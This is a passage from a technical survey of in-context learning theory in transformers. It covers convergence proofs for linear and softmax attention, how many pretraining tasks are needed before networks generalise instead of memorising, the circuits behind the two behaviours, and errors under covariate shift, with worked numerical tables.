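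When the covariance is the identity, Γ is 1 + (d + 1)/N times the identity. The trained layer then takes one step of gradient descent, as in the hand-written construction, with a learning rate set by training. For d = 10 and N = 40, Γ is 1.275 times the identity and the learning rate is 0.784. This shrinkage is fixed in the weights, so even with an infinitely long test prompt, the layer's estimate is only 78% of the true slope.

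The formula also gives the expected squared error for other prompt lengths. In this example, the outputs have a variance of 10.

| Training prompts | 40 test examples | 400 test examples | Endless test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 examples | 2.16 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 400 examples | 2.61 | 0.27 | 0.007 |

Longer training prompts help only if the test prompts are long too. When the test prompt has 40 examples, the layer trained on prompts of 400 does worse than the one trained on shorter prompts, because it shrinks a noisy estimate too little. In general, the error is of order 1/M + 1/N², where M is the length of the test prompt and N is the length of the training prompts.

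The Bayes predictor has zero error in every cell of the table, since ten noise-free examples determine w. All of the layer's error is therefore Bayes gap. Gradient flow has found the best weights this layer can have, but the layer can implement only one step of gradient descent and would need more to solve the regression.

The trained layer also makes linear predictions even when the examples come from a non-linear function. Its error on such prompts approaches that of the best linear predictor as both prompt lengths grow. If y = x² and x is standard normal, that predictor outputs zero for every query.

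### Noise and other priors

Jin and colleagues extended the proof to noisy outputs and to hypotheses that need not be normally distributed. A finite list of regression vectors β is allowed, for example. The inputs are standard normal and the vectors must average to zero. Otherwise only A, the average of ββᵀ, matters. From a suitable start, gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, and with n examples the trained layer predicts

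$$x^\top\Big(\frac{n+1}{n}A+\frac{\mathbb E\|\beta\|^2+\vartheta^2}{n}I\Big)^{-1}A\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i\Big)$$

where ϑ² is the noise variance. Suppose the only hypotheses are the slopes 1 and −1, equally likely, with noise variance 1. After 40 examples, the layer multiplies the average of yᵢxᵢ by 0.93, and its expected squared error is 0.07. The Bayes predictor only has to tell the two slopes apart, which 40 examples nearly always settle, so its error is practically zero. The layer cannot do the same because its weights depend on the list only through A. A normal prior with the same variance would produce exactly the same weights.

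The theorem covers fewer cases than its description suggests. The scale of the starting weights must be below a limit proportional to the square root of A's smallest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue, and so the limit, is zero unless the vectors span all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 vectors because they average to zero. Jin and colleagues' simulations used 32 dimensions and at most 20 vectors. They also used standard random starting weights and, in the main comparison, four layers, so their good results are evidence about cases the theorem doesn't cover.

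A second problem is that the derivation uses one vector for the whole prompt, whereas the paper's model of the mixture draws a new one for each example. With separate draws from a list that averages to zero, the best prediction would always be zero, and the formula would not be a minimum. The result is best read as a theorem about prompts with a single hypothesis.

### Classification of Gaussian mixtures

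Fixing the value weight in advance removes the trap at zero. In the two-weight example, setting v = 1 leaves 1.05u² − 2u + 1, which is a parabola. *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this simplification for a different task. Each prompt contains points from two equally common classes, labelled 1 and −1, and the layer outputs the probability that the query belongs to class 1.

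Training adjusts only one matrix, W, which enters the prediction linearly before a logistic function. The expected log loss is then strictly convex in W. From any start, gradient descent with a suitable finite step size converges to the best W, and the squared distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The logistic function rules out an exact formula for the best W, but Shen and colleagues show that the best W differs from 2Λ⁻¹ by an amount of order 1/N. Here Λ is the covariance within each class, which must be the same for both classes and for all prompts.

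As the training and test prompts grow, the predicted probability approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Lambda^{-1}x\big)}$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the two classes. This is the exact probability of class 1, and using it to classify is called linear discriminant analysis. The error in the probability is of order 1/N + 1/√M. Shen and colleagues prove similar results for more than two classes.

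In this case a single linear layer does approach the optimal prediction, but only because the class means are assumed to have equal length, measured relative to Λ. If the lengths differ, the correct formula contains an additional constant, which the layer cannot produce. Suppose the inputs are single numbers with variance 1 and the class means are 1 and 3. The best boundary is at 2, but the layer puts it at 0 however long the prompt is, and classifies 58% of points correctly instead of 84%. The shifted class means that Chaudhry and Gadkari used in their likelihood-ratio experiment break the same assumption.

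### Softmax attention that copies

*Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025) keeps the softmax and allows non-linear functions, but it simplifies the inputs, which can take only K fixed values, each pair about Δ apart. A constant L limits how fast the functions can change. Every input value must also have another at which the output differs by an amount of order LΔ, because otherwise training would not push the model to tell the two apart.

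The network has one softmax layer with a single trained key–query matrix whose entries all start at zero, so every example gets equal attention at first. If four input values with outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common in the prompt, the untrained layer predicts the average, 1.5, for a query whose correct output is 3. Training raises the attention on examples whose input matches the query. When those examples get 90% of the attention and the others share the rest evenly, the prediction is 2.8.

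Li, Duan and Liang prove that gradient descent brings the expected loss down to order ε² and the attention on other inputs down to order ε. Progress becomes slow near the end, because the gradient that raises the matching score is proportional to the square of the attention still on other inputs. At a fixed learning rate, each tenfold reduction in that attention can take up to about 100 times as many steps. The theorem's bound on the number of steps, for functions that don't change too fast, is of order

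$$\frac{K\ln(K/\varepsilon)}{\eta\,\delta^2L^2\Delta^2}$$

where η is the learning rate and δ limits how unevenly the inputs may occur in a prompt. This depends on 1/ε only through a logarithm, so δ must be about as small as ε for the bound to agree with the shrinking gradient. Functions that change faster, or inputs that lie further apart, make training quicker because different examples then have clearly different outputs. Above a threshold for L of order 1/(Δδ), the gradients are so large that stable training needs smaller steps, and the bound gains a factor of 1/ε.

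The trained layer works on functions absent from pretraining because it copies the outputs of examples with the same input as the query, without inferring the function. This requires prompts in which every input value appears often, and the proof assumes a length of order K³, or about a million examples for 100 values. A network that had inferred a linear function could also predict the output for an input absent from the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore place their separation condition on the inputs, rather than on the hypotheses as in the identification theorems.

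### Retrieving a task concept

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, study training on prompts that are closer to language. A prompt might list the pairs Japan and Tokyo, and France and Paris, and end with China. Earlier experiments had found that language models can answer such prompts by extracting a vector for the task ("capital of") and adding it to the vector for the query word ("China").

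In Bu and colleagues' model, each task has a vector a and a second vector b whose sign distinguishes its words. A word is 0.1a + b or 0.1a − b, plus noise, and the matching answers are a + b and a − b. Each task has only two basic word–answer pairs, although words may also carry vectors from other tasks. Adding a to the word 0.1a + b gives 1.1a + b, which is closer in direction to the correct answer, a + b, than to anything else in the vocabulary.

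The network is more realistic than those in the other proofs. It has a softmax layer with separate key, query and value matrices that all start from small random entries. It normalises the layer's output to length one and adds it to the query word through a residual connection. Training uses gradient descent with finite steps on a finite sample to minimise the log loss of language modelling.

The result depends on the training data. If the network trains on question–answer sentences, which name the task before giving a word and its answer, its error on prompts made of word pairs falls below any chosen ε at some point in training, provided the test prompts are long enough and the noise is small. If it trains on word-pair prompts themselves, its error stays above a constant, about 20% in the simulation.

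The cause is the vector b. The part of a question that the layer attends to contains a but not b. The examples in a word-pair prompt contain both, and training makes the value matrix pass on b as well as a. Suppose the query is 0.1a + b and the layer outputs a − b, normalised to length one. Their sum is 0.81a + 0.29b. Its inner product is 0.78 with the correct answer, also scaled to length one, but 0.81 with the task vector a alone, so the network gives the wrong output.

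All the task vectors and b vectors are at right angles to one another, so an example of one task adds nothing to the score of another unless its words happen to contain the other task's vector. If "capital of" and "largest city in" had task vectors with a cosine of 0.9, every example of the first task would also count 90% as much towards the second. Right angles require at least as many dimensions as there are vectors. The theorem also assumes that the noise vector in each word is short compared with the task vectors.

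When a prompt fits several tasks, Bu and colleagues expect the layer to output a weighted average of the tasks' vectors. They compare this with Bayesian averaging but do not show that the weights equal the posterior probabilities. The theorem concerns whether the layer picks the right answer, which it can do even with quite inaccurate weights.

### When no single attention layer suffices

In the regression proofs, one fixed matrix can undo the input covariance because all prompts share it. Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, analyze a problem where the covariance changes with the hypothesis. Each example has two sets of inputs, such as an image and its caption, and both are noisy views of one hidden number. The output is a multiple ζ of that number. A vector m, drawn anew for every prompt, gives the strength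 with which the hidden number appears in each input. Given m and ζ, the best prediction for a query x is

$$\frac{\zeta}{1+\|m\|^2}\;m\cdot x$$

In a long prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches ζm, so the layer has to multiply the average by 1/(1 + ‖m‖²). This factor is 0.5 if ‖m‖² is 1, and 0.1 if ‖m‖² is 9. A layer with a fixed factor of 0.2 would predict 40% of the right value in the first case and 200% in the second.

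Barnfield and colleagues prove that no choice of weights avoids this problem if ‖m‖ and ζ have continuous distributions. For any fixed weights, a single layer of linear attention, or of softmax attention with any finite number of heads, has zero probability of approaching the best prediction as the test prompt grows. Softmax doesn't help because the inputs and outputs within each prompt are jointly normal. In an infinitely long prompt, the softmax-weighted average of normal vectors is their covariance matrix times the vector of coefficients in the attention scores, which is also what linear attention computes.

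The theorem applies to attention without feed-forward layers, so it does not contradict the constructions of Ma and colleagues or Wakayama and Suzuki, which include such layers.

Barnfield and colleagues' solution is to use many attention layers. Their network keeps a matrix F with one column per example, starting from zero, and each layer compares it with the original inputs X. (They call this cross-attention because the queries come from F and the keys and values from X.) In the simplest version, with L examples in the prompt, a layer computes

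$$F_{t}=F_{t-1}+\alpha\Big(X-\frac{XX^\top}{L}F_{t-1}\Big)$$

Repeating this step brings F closer to the inputs multiplied by their inverse covariance, which the network computes separately for each prompt. A final linear attention layer uses F in place of X to make the prediction.

The only trained weight is α. Barnfield and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges at every depth, and that α approaches 2/(2 + m₋ + m₊) as the depth grows, where m₋ and m₊ are the smallest and largest possible values of ‖m‖². This value minimises the worst-case error. If ‖m‖² ranges from 1 to 9, α is 1/6 and each layer multiplies the error by at most 2/3, so at most about 2% remains after ten layers. If the range is 1 to 99, the factor is 0.96 and guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about 100 layers.

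With infinitely long prompts and unlimited depth, the prediction therefore matches the Bayes predictor. A second theorem shows that training reaches the same limit when the weights on X and on the attention term are trained separately, although the loss is no longer convex and the initial weights must lie in a specified range. Both theorems assume fixed key and query matrices and infinitely long training prompts. In experiments with full weight matrices that could differ between layers, the trained networks still undid each prompt's covariance, which suggests that the mechanism does not depend on training so few parameters.

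### Simplifications that remain

The table compares the six training results. In its last column, N and M are the lengths of the training and test prompts.

| Result | Attention | Trained weights | Start | Main data assumption | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One linear layer | Two merged matrices | Special | Same input covariance in all prompts | Order 1/M + 1/N² |
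| Jin and colleagues | One linear layer | Two merged matrices | Special | Hypotheses average to zero and span all directions | Falls as prompts grow |
| Shen and colleagues | One linear layer | One matrix | Any | Shared covariance, means of equal length | Order 1/N + 1/√M |
| Li and colleagues | One softmax layer | One merged matrix | Zero | K separated inputs, no noise | Order ε² |
| Bu and colleagues | One softmax layer | Separate key, query and value matrices | Small and random | Concepts at right angles | Below ε or constant, depending on training data |
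| Barnfield and colleagues | Many linear layers | One or two numbers | Specified range for two numbers | Bounded signal strength | Zero in the limit |

The most common simplifications are a single layer and an infinite supply of pretraining prompts. In the table, only Bu and colleagues train on a finite sample, and only they keep the key and query matrices separate. Both extensions rely on the very regular geometry of the concepts. Barnfield and colleagues handle multiple layers by reducing the trained weights to one or two numbers. They also cite a 2024 proof by Gatmiry and colleagues that, when all prompts share a covariance, gradient flow can train a repeatedly applied linear layer to take several steps of gradient descent.

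Softmax is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Besides the two softmax results in the table, *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reports fast global convergence with preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step. Feed-forward layers are a larger gap, because none of the six proofs covers training a non-linear one. Yet in the theorems of Ma and colleagues and of Wakayama and Suzuki, the networks that come arbitrarily close to the Bayes predictor use such layers for nearly all of the computation.

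## How many pretraining tasks are needed

Most of the proofs about training assume that a new hypothesis is drawn for every pretraining prompt. If the pretraining data instead contain only k hypotheses, each repeated many times, a network can also lower its loss by storing them in its weights and using the examples in a prompt only to choose among them. This fails on any hypothesis that isn't stored, whereas a general rule such as least squares also works on new ones. The k needed for training to produce the general rule depends on the architecture, the dimension of the problem and the length of training.

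### Choosing a stored task or fitting a new one

Both strategies have exact formulas in linear regression with normal noise of variance σ². If the pretraining tasks are the weight vectors w₁, …, w_k, all equally common, the Bayes predictor multiplies the query by

$$\hat w_{\text{discrete}}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,e^{-S_j/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-S_j/(2\sigma^2)}},\qquad S_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-w_j\cdot x_i)^2$$

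This is the discrete Bayes predictor. S_j is the total squared error of w_j on the examples, so the formula is a softmax-weighted average of the stored vectors, the same average that Pathak and colleagues' hand-written network computes. If the weight vectors come from a standard normal distribution instead, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

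Here X has one input per row and y lists the outputs. Ridge regression needs the noise level but no list of tasks.

Suppose the pretraining tasks are the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and σ² is 0.25. A prompt comes from the vector (1, 1), which is not among them. Its two examples are the input (1, 0) with output 1.1 and the input (0, 1) with output 0.9. The pretraining vectors have total squared errors of 1.62, 1.22 and 8.02 on these examples, so their posterior weights are 0.31, 0.69 and almost zero. Their weighted average is (0.62, 0.69), while ridge regression gives (0.88, 0.72).

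The table shows both predictions for the query (2, 1). In the 20-example prompts, each input occurs ten times and the average outputs are unchanged. The last two rows use prompts from the stored vector (0, 1), with average outputs of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Vector behind the prompt | Examples | Correct output | Discrete Bayes | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), new | 2 | 3 | 1.93 | 2.48 |
| (1, 1), new | 20 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.02 |
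| (0, 1), stored | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1), stored | 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

On the new task, more examples make the discrete predictor worse. Its posterior concentrates on (0, 1), the closest stored vector. The vector (1, 1) has a prior probability of zero, so no number of examples can make its posterior probability positive. On the stored task, the discrete predictor is the better method because two examples are enough to rule out the other stored vectors.

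Storing more tasks solves the problem only in low dimensions. With 100 random tasks in two dimensions, a new task vector is typically about 0.2 from the nearest stored one. With 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions, the distance is about 0.9, and halving it would take 2⁸ = 256 times as many tasks.

### The threshold in trained transformers

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of the two predictors a transformer learns. They drew a fixed set of eight-dimensional tasks and trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style network on 128 million prompts of 16 examples. Every prompt had new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25, but its task came from the fixed set. They compared the network's predictions with those of both predictors, on the pretraining tasks and on new ones.

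With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the discrete Bayes predictor. It was close to optimal on the pretraining tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions gradually approached those of ridge regression, and it did far better on new tasks than the discrete predictor.

To test whether this gradual change hid a sharp one, Raventós and colleagues used larger batches to give the network two and four times as many prompts per task. The extra training moved its predictions away from ridge regression when there were up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but closer to it when there were 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more. The threshold was the same when they trained for more steps instead of using larger batches. A smaller, four-layer network had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change that.

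The result above the threshold is surprising because the discrete Bayes predictor has the lowest possible pretraining loss. Even with 32,768 tasks, about a dozen examples usually identify the right one, so a network that had stored them all would clearly beat ridge regression towards the end of each pretraining prompt. Raventós and colleagues call the network's behavior non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayes predictor for the pretraining prior, which gives each of the k tasks a probability of 1/k. But ridge regression is the Bayes predictor for the normal distribution from which they drew those tasks, so the network's predictions match Bayesian inference with a broader prior than the one its pretraining prompts followed.

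Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network blurs its stored vectors together because it cannot store thousands of them precisely. They replaced each stored vector with a small normal distribution, whose width they tuned for the best results on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed this smoothed predictor.

The threshold grew only moderately with the dimension. In a larger network, with twice as many examples per prompt as dimensions, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of weight vectors grows exponentially with the dimension. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate. In the small network, greater width or depth raised the threshold.

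### One prompt per task

These experiments give no formula for the number of tasks. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), gives one for a single linear attention layer. They merge all the layer's weights into one d × d matrix, which makes the loss convex. The layer then takes one gradient step, with this matrix in place of the learning rate. Training uses one prompt per task, and stochastic gradient descent processes each prompt once, with a shrinking step size.

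With d inputs and k pretraining tasks, their bound on the excess error, relative to the best matrix, is of order d²/k in the worst case, when all inputs vary equally. The layer has d² weights to learn and gets one prompt for each task. Fewer tasks are enough if some inputs vary much less than others, because errors in those inputs' weights hardly affect the predictions. Suppose the input variances sum to one and each prompt has 20 examples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching an excess error of 0.01 takes about a million tasks with 100 equally variable inputs, but about 50,000 when each input has half the variance of the one before, however many inputs there are.

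The best matrix need not be close to the Bayes predictor. Wu and colleagues prove that its error matches that of ridge regression up to a constant factor if the test prompts are about as long as the pretraining prompts and the noise is at least comparable to the signal. The noise condition excludes Zhang and colleagues' noise-free setting. When the prompt lengths differ, the error can be much larger. If the input variances fall as 1/i² and the layer was trained on prompts of 10,000 examples, its error on prompts of 100 examples is about ten times that of ridge regression.

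Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, although Wu and colleagues present it as consistent with them. In the theorem's setting, each task supplies only one prompt, so storing the task doesn't help the network. To explain memorisation, a theory has to treat the number of tasks and the number of prompts separately.

### Letting the dimension grow

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, make that separation. They analyze almost the same layer, but instead of an upper bound they derive the error itself, in the limit of infinite dimension d. For the limit to be informative, the other quantities have to grow at suitable rates:

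- The number of examples per prompt grows in proportion to d, because a prompt needs about that many to determine d weights.
- The number of tasks k also grows in proportion to d, because about d tasks are needed to show how weight vectors vary in every direction.
- The number of pretraining prompts grows in proportion to d², because the layer has about d² weights to fit.

For d = 100, ratios of one correspond to 100 examples, 100 tasks and 10,000 prompts.

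The prediction is a weighted sum of about d² numbers, most of them the product of one entry of the query and one entry of the average of yᵢxᵢ. Pretraining is therefore a ridge regression with about d² unknown weights. Its solution depends on the pretraining data through a very large covariance matrix. The matrix's entries vary from one random dataset to the next, but the distribution of its eigenvalues barely changes and, by random matrix theory, approaches a fixed curve as the matrix grows. For example, the sample covariance matrix of 4d standard normal vectors in d dimensions has eigenvalues spread between 0.25 and 2.25, although the true covariance matrix has all eigenvalues equal to 1. The layer's error averages over the eigenvalues, so it also approaches a fixed number, including the constant factors.

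Lu and colleagues rely on heuristic arguments for some steps and say what a full proof would still require. Their simulations at d = 100 agree closely with the curves.

### A peak in the error at d² prompts

If there are many tasks and examples relative to d, the formula for the error on new tasks is short. With τ for the number of prompts divided by d², ρ for the noise variance, and almost no penalty on the layer's weights, it is

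$$1-\tau+\frac{\rho}{1-\tau}\ \text{ for }\tau<1,\qquad \frac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau-1}\ \text{ for }\tau>1$$

The noise-free outputs have variance 1. The table gives the error for d = 100 and ρ = 0.01. The lowest possible error is also 0.01, because predictions are scored against noisy outputs.

| Pretraining prompts | Squared error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.52 |
| 9,000 | 0.20 |
| 9,900 | 1.01 |
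| 10,100 | 1.01 |
| 11,000 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 |

As the number of pretraining prompts grows, the error falls, rises to a peak at 10,000 prompts and falls again, a pattern called double descent. At the peak, the number of prompts equals the number of weights, so only one setting of the weights fits every pretraining output exactly. That setting also fits the noise, which requires very large weights in the directions that the data barely determine. With more prompts, an exact fit becomes impossible and the noise averages out.

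A penalty on large weights flattens the peak. Lu and colleagues don't expect double descent in language models, because those models usually see each piece of text only once, whereas this layer fits a fixed dataset as closely as possible.

### The transition at one task per dimension

Lu and colleagues measure memorisation by subtracting the error on pretraining tasks from the error on new ones. When prompts are long, numerous and nearly noise-free, this gap is close to 1 − k/d if the number of pretraining tasks, k, is below the number of dimensions, d, and close to zero if k is above d. In 100 dimensions, the gap is close to 0.5 with 50 tasks, 0.1 with 90, and zero with more than 100.

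As in Jin and colleagues' formula, the layer depends on its pretraining tasks only through the average of ββᵀ over their weight vectors β. Fifty vectors span only 50 of the 100 dimensions, and the layer learns to discard everything outside that span. A random new weight vector has half its squared length outside the span, which accounts for the gap of 0.5. Once the tasks span the whole space, the layer discards nothing, and a long prompt can determine any weight vector.

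The sharp corner at k = d appears only as the prompts become very long relative to d. If the number of examples in a prompt is a fixed multiple of d, the gap shrinks smoothly, roughly as d/k when there are many tasks. For the discrete Bayes predictor, closing the gap takes a number of tasks exponential in d.

In eight dimensions the corner would be at 8 tasks, but Raventós and colleagues found their threshold above 16,000. A linear layer can memorise which directions the tasks span but cannot store a list of tasks, so it must use the general rule once the tasks span the whole space. The deep transformer can store tasks, and the threshold is the number of tasks above which longer training no longer leads it to store them. In both results the number of tasks needed grows about in proportion to the dimension, but the constants differ by a factor of about 2,000.

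### Small dimensions and softmax attention

Several effects that matter when d is small disappear in the limit. The layer has d² + d weights, which is 1% more than d² at d = 100 but 12% more at d = 8. Eight random vectors in eight dimensions nearly always span the space, but they are often close to linearly dependent, so the error can vary widely from one set of tasks to another. In the limit, d and d + 10 tasks also count as the same, since their ratio tends to one. In two or three dimensions, a few hundred tasks cover the space well, which makes memorising and generalising hard to distinguish.

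Lu and colleagues also tested more realistic networks, at d = 20, 40 and 80. The scaling and the qualitative patterns carried over, but the exact curves didn't. Double descent appeared in a transformer with softmax attention alone and in deeper ones with feedforward layers. The number of prompts at which these networks could no longer fit the data exactly grew as d^1.66 with softmax attention alone, and as d^2.13 and d^2.08 with two and three full blocks. In the two-block network, the gap between new and pretraining tasks closed at somewhat fewer than d tasks.

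Later papers extend the analysis to other tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) considers outputs that depend on a single linear combination of the inputs, and compares a learner with fixed features to one that learns its features. More tasks narrowed the gap for both, but with fixed features, accuracy on the pretraining tasks also fell. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) allows the pretraining and test tasks to have different covariances. In that case more pretraining tasks can increase the test error, so the number of tasks alone doesn't determine how well a network generalises.

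### The circuits behind the two behaviors

Researchers have used Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, instead of regression to study how a network memorises or generalises internally. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains, most of them with ten states. A network can predict the next state by working out which stored chain produced the sequence, or by relying only on counts from the sequence itself. Either method can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which makes four possible algorithms.

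A weighted average of the four algorithms reproduced the trained networks' predictions almost perfectly. The weights changed during training. With 64 chains, the network first learned to count pairs and did well on new chains, but then slowly switched to using the stored chains, and its predictions for new ones got worse. Park and colleagues could predict this decline from weights fitted only to sequences from the pretraining chains. A network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains before it counted pairs at all, compared with 64 for the narrower one. This agrees with the effect of network size on the regression threshold.

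*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced the circuits in the same kind of network by removing one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed.

The generalising circuit is an induction head, a pair of attention layers that looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and uses no information about the pretraining chains. The first layer copies each state's predecessor into that state's position. The second attends to the positions whose predecessor matches the current state and averages the states there. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the states B, C and B have followed A, so the circuit assigns B a probability of two thirds.

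The memorising circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, works as follows:

1. The first attention and feedforward layers encode each pair of neighboring states as a vector.
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors almost uniformly over the sequence. The result is a task vector, which summarises the evidence about which chain is present.
3. The second feedforward layer combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the stored probabilities for the next one.

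The trained softmax network has the encoder, average and decoder that Wakayama and Suzuki assume in their finite-data theorem. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one sequence's task vector with that of a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the other chain. Linear readouts of the task vector also recovered the posterior over the stored chains better than they recovered the transition frequencies.

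The same circuit can also generalise, so the circuit alone does not determine whether a network memorises. In a simplified model without an induction head, the circuit learned to read transition probabilities from the task vector when there were many chains and the vector had about 100 entries, one for each possible pair of states.

### Two thresholds and the length of training

Gibson and colleagues found that which circuit the network uses depends on two thresholds in the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, memorisation develops before the induction head can form. Near 94 chains, the random starting weights determine whether a network soon forms an induction head or never does. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled this threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised it about tenfold. These results are good evidence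 that the relative speed of the two circuits sets the lower threshold, as *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* had argued for an earlier task.

Above 94 chains, the network generalises first and may memorise later. The switch to memorising takes longer with more chains, and Gibson and colleagues extrapolate that it would never happen above about 7,000. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network memorises, gives about 5,000. The researchers attribute this limit mainly to the decoder. In the stripped-down model, removing one hidden layer from the decoder reduced the limit tenfold, while adding one to the encoder made little difference.

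*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the early success on new tasks by writing the memorising predictor as a sum of terms of increasing degree. The low-degree terms together approximate the generalising predictor. The network learns these terms first, so it generalises before it has fitted the details of its particular task set. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studies documents generated from a fixed set of topics. There too, the general solution comes first if there are enough topics, and it lasts longer when there are more.

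Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict when the switch happens. They model a network's output as an average of a memorising and a generalising predictor, and let the log odds between the two depend on the number of training steps t:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})}=\gamma\,t^{\,1-a}\,\Delta L-\Delta C$$

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in pretraining loss. ΔC is the penalty for its greater complexity, estimated by compressing its code together with the stored tasks. γ, a and one exponent inside ΔC are fitted to trained networks. Early in training the penalty is larger than the loss term, so the network generalises. The loss term grows as training continues, and the network switches to memorising when the two are equal. If a were 0.5, doubling ΔC would make the switch come four times as late.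 Adding tasks raises ΔC and reduces ΔL, so the training needed to reach the switch grows faster than the number of tasks.

The model explained 97% of the variation in the predictions of networks trained on linear regression, and did about as well on drawing balls from urns and on a classification task. Two predictors are therefore enough to describe the behavior, but training may not actually weigh loss against complexity, since other explanations of why the general rule comes first could lead to a similar formula.

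Wurgaft and colleagues also use the model to reconsider what counts as "non-Bayesian". A network biased toward simple predictors can follow Bayes' rule at the level of whole strategies, even when its predictions differ from those of the discrete Bayes predictor.

The urn experiments conflict with Raventós and colleagues' account of what happens with many tasks. Networks kept drifting slowly towards the memorising predictor even when there were many urns, so a threshold found in a finite training run could mark the point where the drift becomes too slow to detect. The accompanying formula does allow generalisation to last indefinitely if the memorising and generalising predictors become practically identical. The capacity limit of Gibson and colleagues would also make generalisation permanent, for a different reason, but that limit is an extrapolation. No finite run can distinguish a network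 that never switches to memorising from one that would have switched after training stopped.

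## Prompts unlike the pretraining data

The pretraining loss is an average over pretraining prompts, so it constrains a network only on prompts that pretraining can produce. For example, suppose the second coordinate of every pretraining input is zero. Two networks that agree on all such prompts have the same loss, even if one handles any input correctly and the other fails when the second coordinate is nonzero. A theorem that assumes only a low pretraining loss applies equally to both networks. A guarantee for prompts that pretraining can't produce therefore needs a further assumption, for example about the architecture, the training procedure or how smoothly the predictions vary.

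When pretraining inputs are normally distributed, every prompt is in the support of the pretraining distribution, even prompts that have almost no chance of appearing in training. For example, if pretraining prompts have 40 standard normal inputs in 10 dimensions and the inputs are doubled at test time, the 400 numbers in a test prompt have an average square of about 4. The chance that a pretraining prompt reaches this average is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so no training run will include one.

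Even a perfect copy of the Bayes predictor can fail on hypotheses absent from pretraining. With noisy outputs, it converges to the closest pretraining task, as in the regression example with three stored vectors. Without noise, no pretraining task may fit the prompt, in which case Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

### Inputs on a different scale

The effect of covariate shift on a single linear attention layer can be calculated exactly. After training on 40-example prompts with standard normal inputs in 10 dimensions, the layer of Zhang and colleagues divides the average of yᵢxᵢ by 1.275. If the test inputs have a covariance of 4 times the identity, this average approaches 4w in a long prompt, where w is the true slope, so the layer's estimate approaches 4w/1.275, or about 3.1w. The resulting squared error is 4.6 times that of answering zero to every query, whereas least squares recovers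 w at any input scale. Longer training prompts make the layer's error worse, because they bring the divisor closer to 1 and the estimate closer to 4w.

Zhang and colleagues point out that in long prompts the same layer also works for any weight vector, however large. It continues to work when only the query's distribution changes, because the covariance of the examples still cancels the learned matrix.

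An obvious remedy is to vary the covariance during pretraining, but for a single linear layer this doesn't work. Suppose each input coordinate has a variance λ, drawn anew for every prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. In a long prompt, a layer that multiplies the average by g estimates gλ times the true slope in that coordinate. Its expected squared error is proportional to the average of λ(gλ − 1)², which is lowest at

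$$g=\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb E[\lambda^3]}=\frac{2}{6}=\frac13$$

The estimate is correct only when λ is 3, and it is too small for 95% of coordinates. A third of the output variance remains as error, even though these test prompts come from the pretraining distribution. The error therefore comes from the architecture, which, unlike Barnfield and colleagues' multi-layer network, can't compute a different correction for each prompt.

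Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 networks in 20 dimensions. A network trained on a single covariance still worked when the variances in the test prompts were random with mean 1, but failed when the mean was 4 or 9. Training on random variances helped the network handle larger means, though it was still less accurate than least squares at a mean of 9. The error also rose sharply when test prompts were longer than the training prompts. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the prompt, and they suspect that the vectors for positions beyond the training length keep their random starting values.

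### How much a stability bound helps

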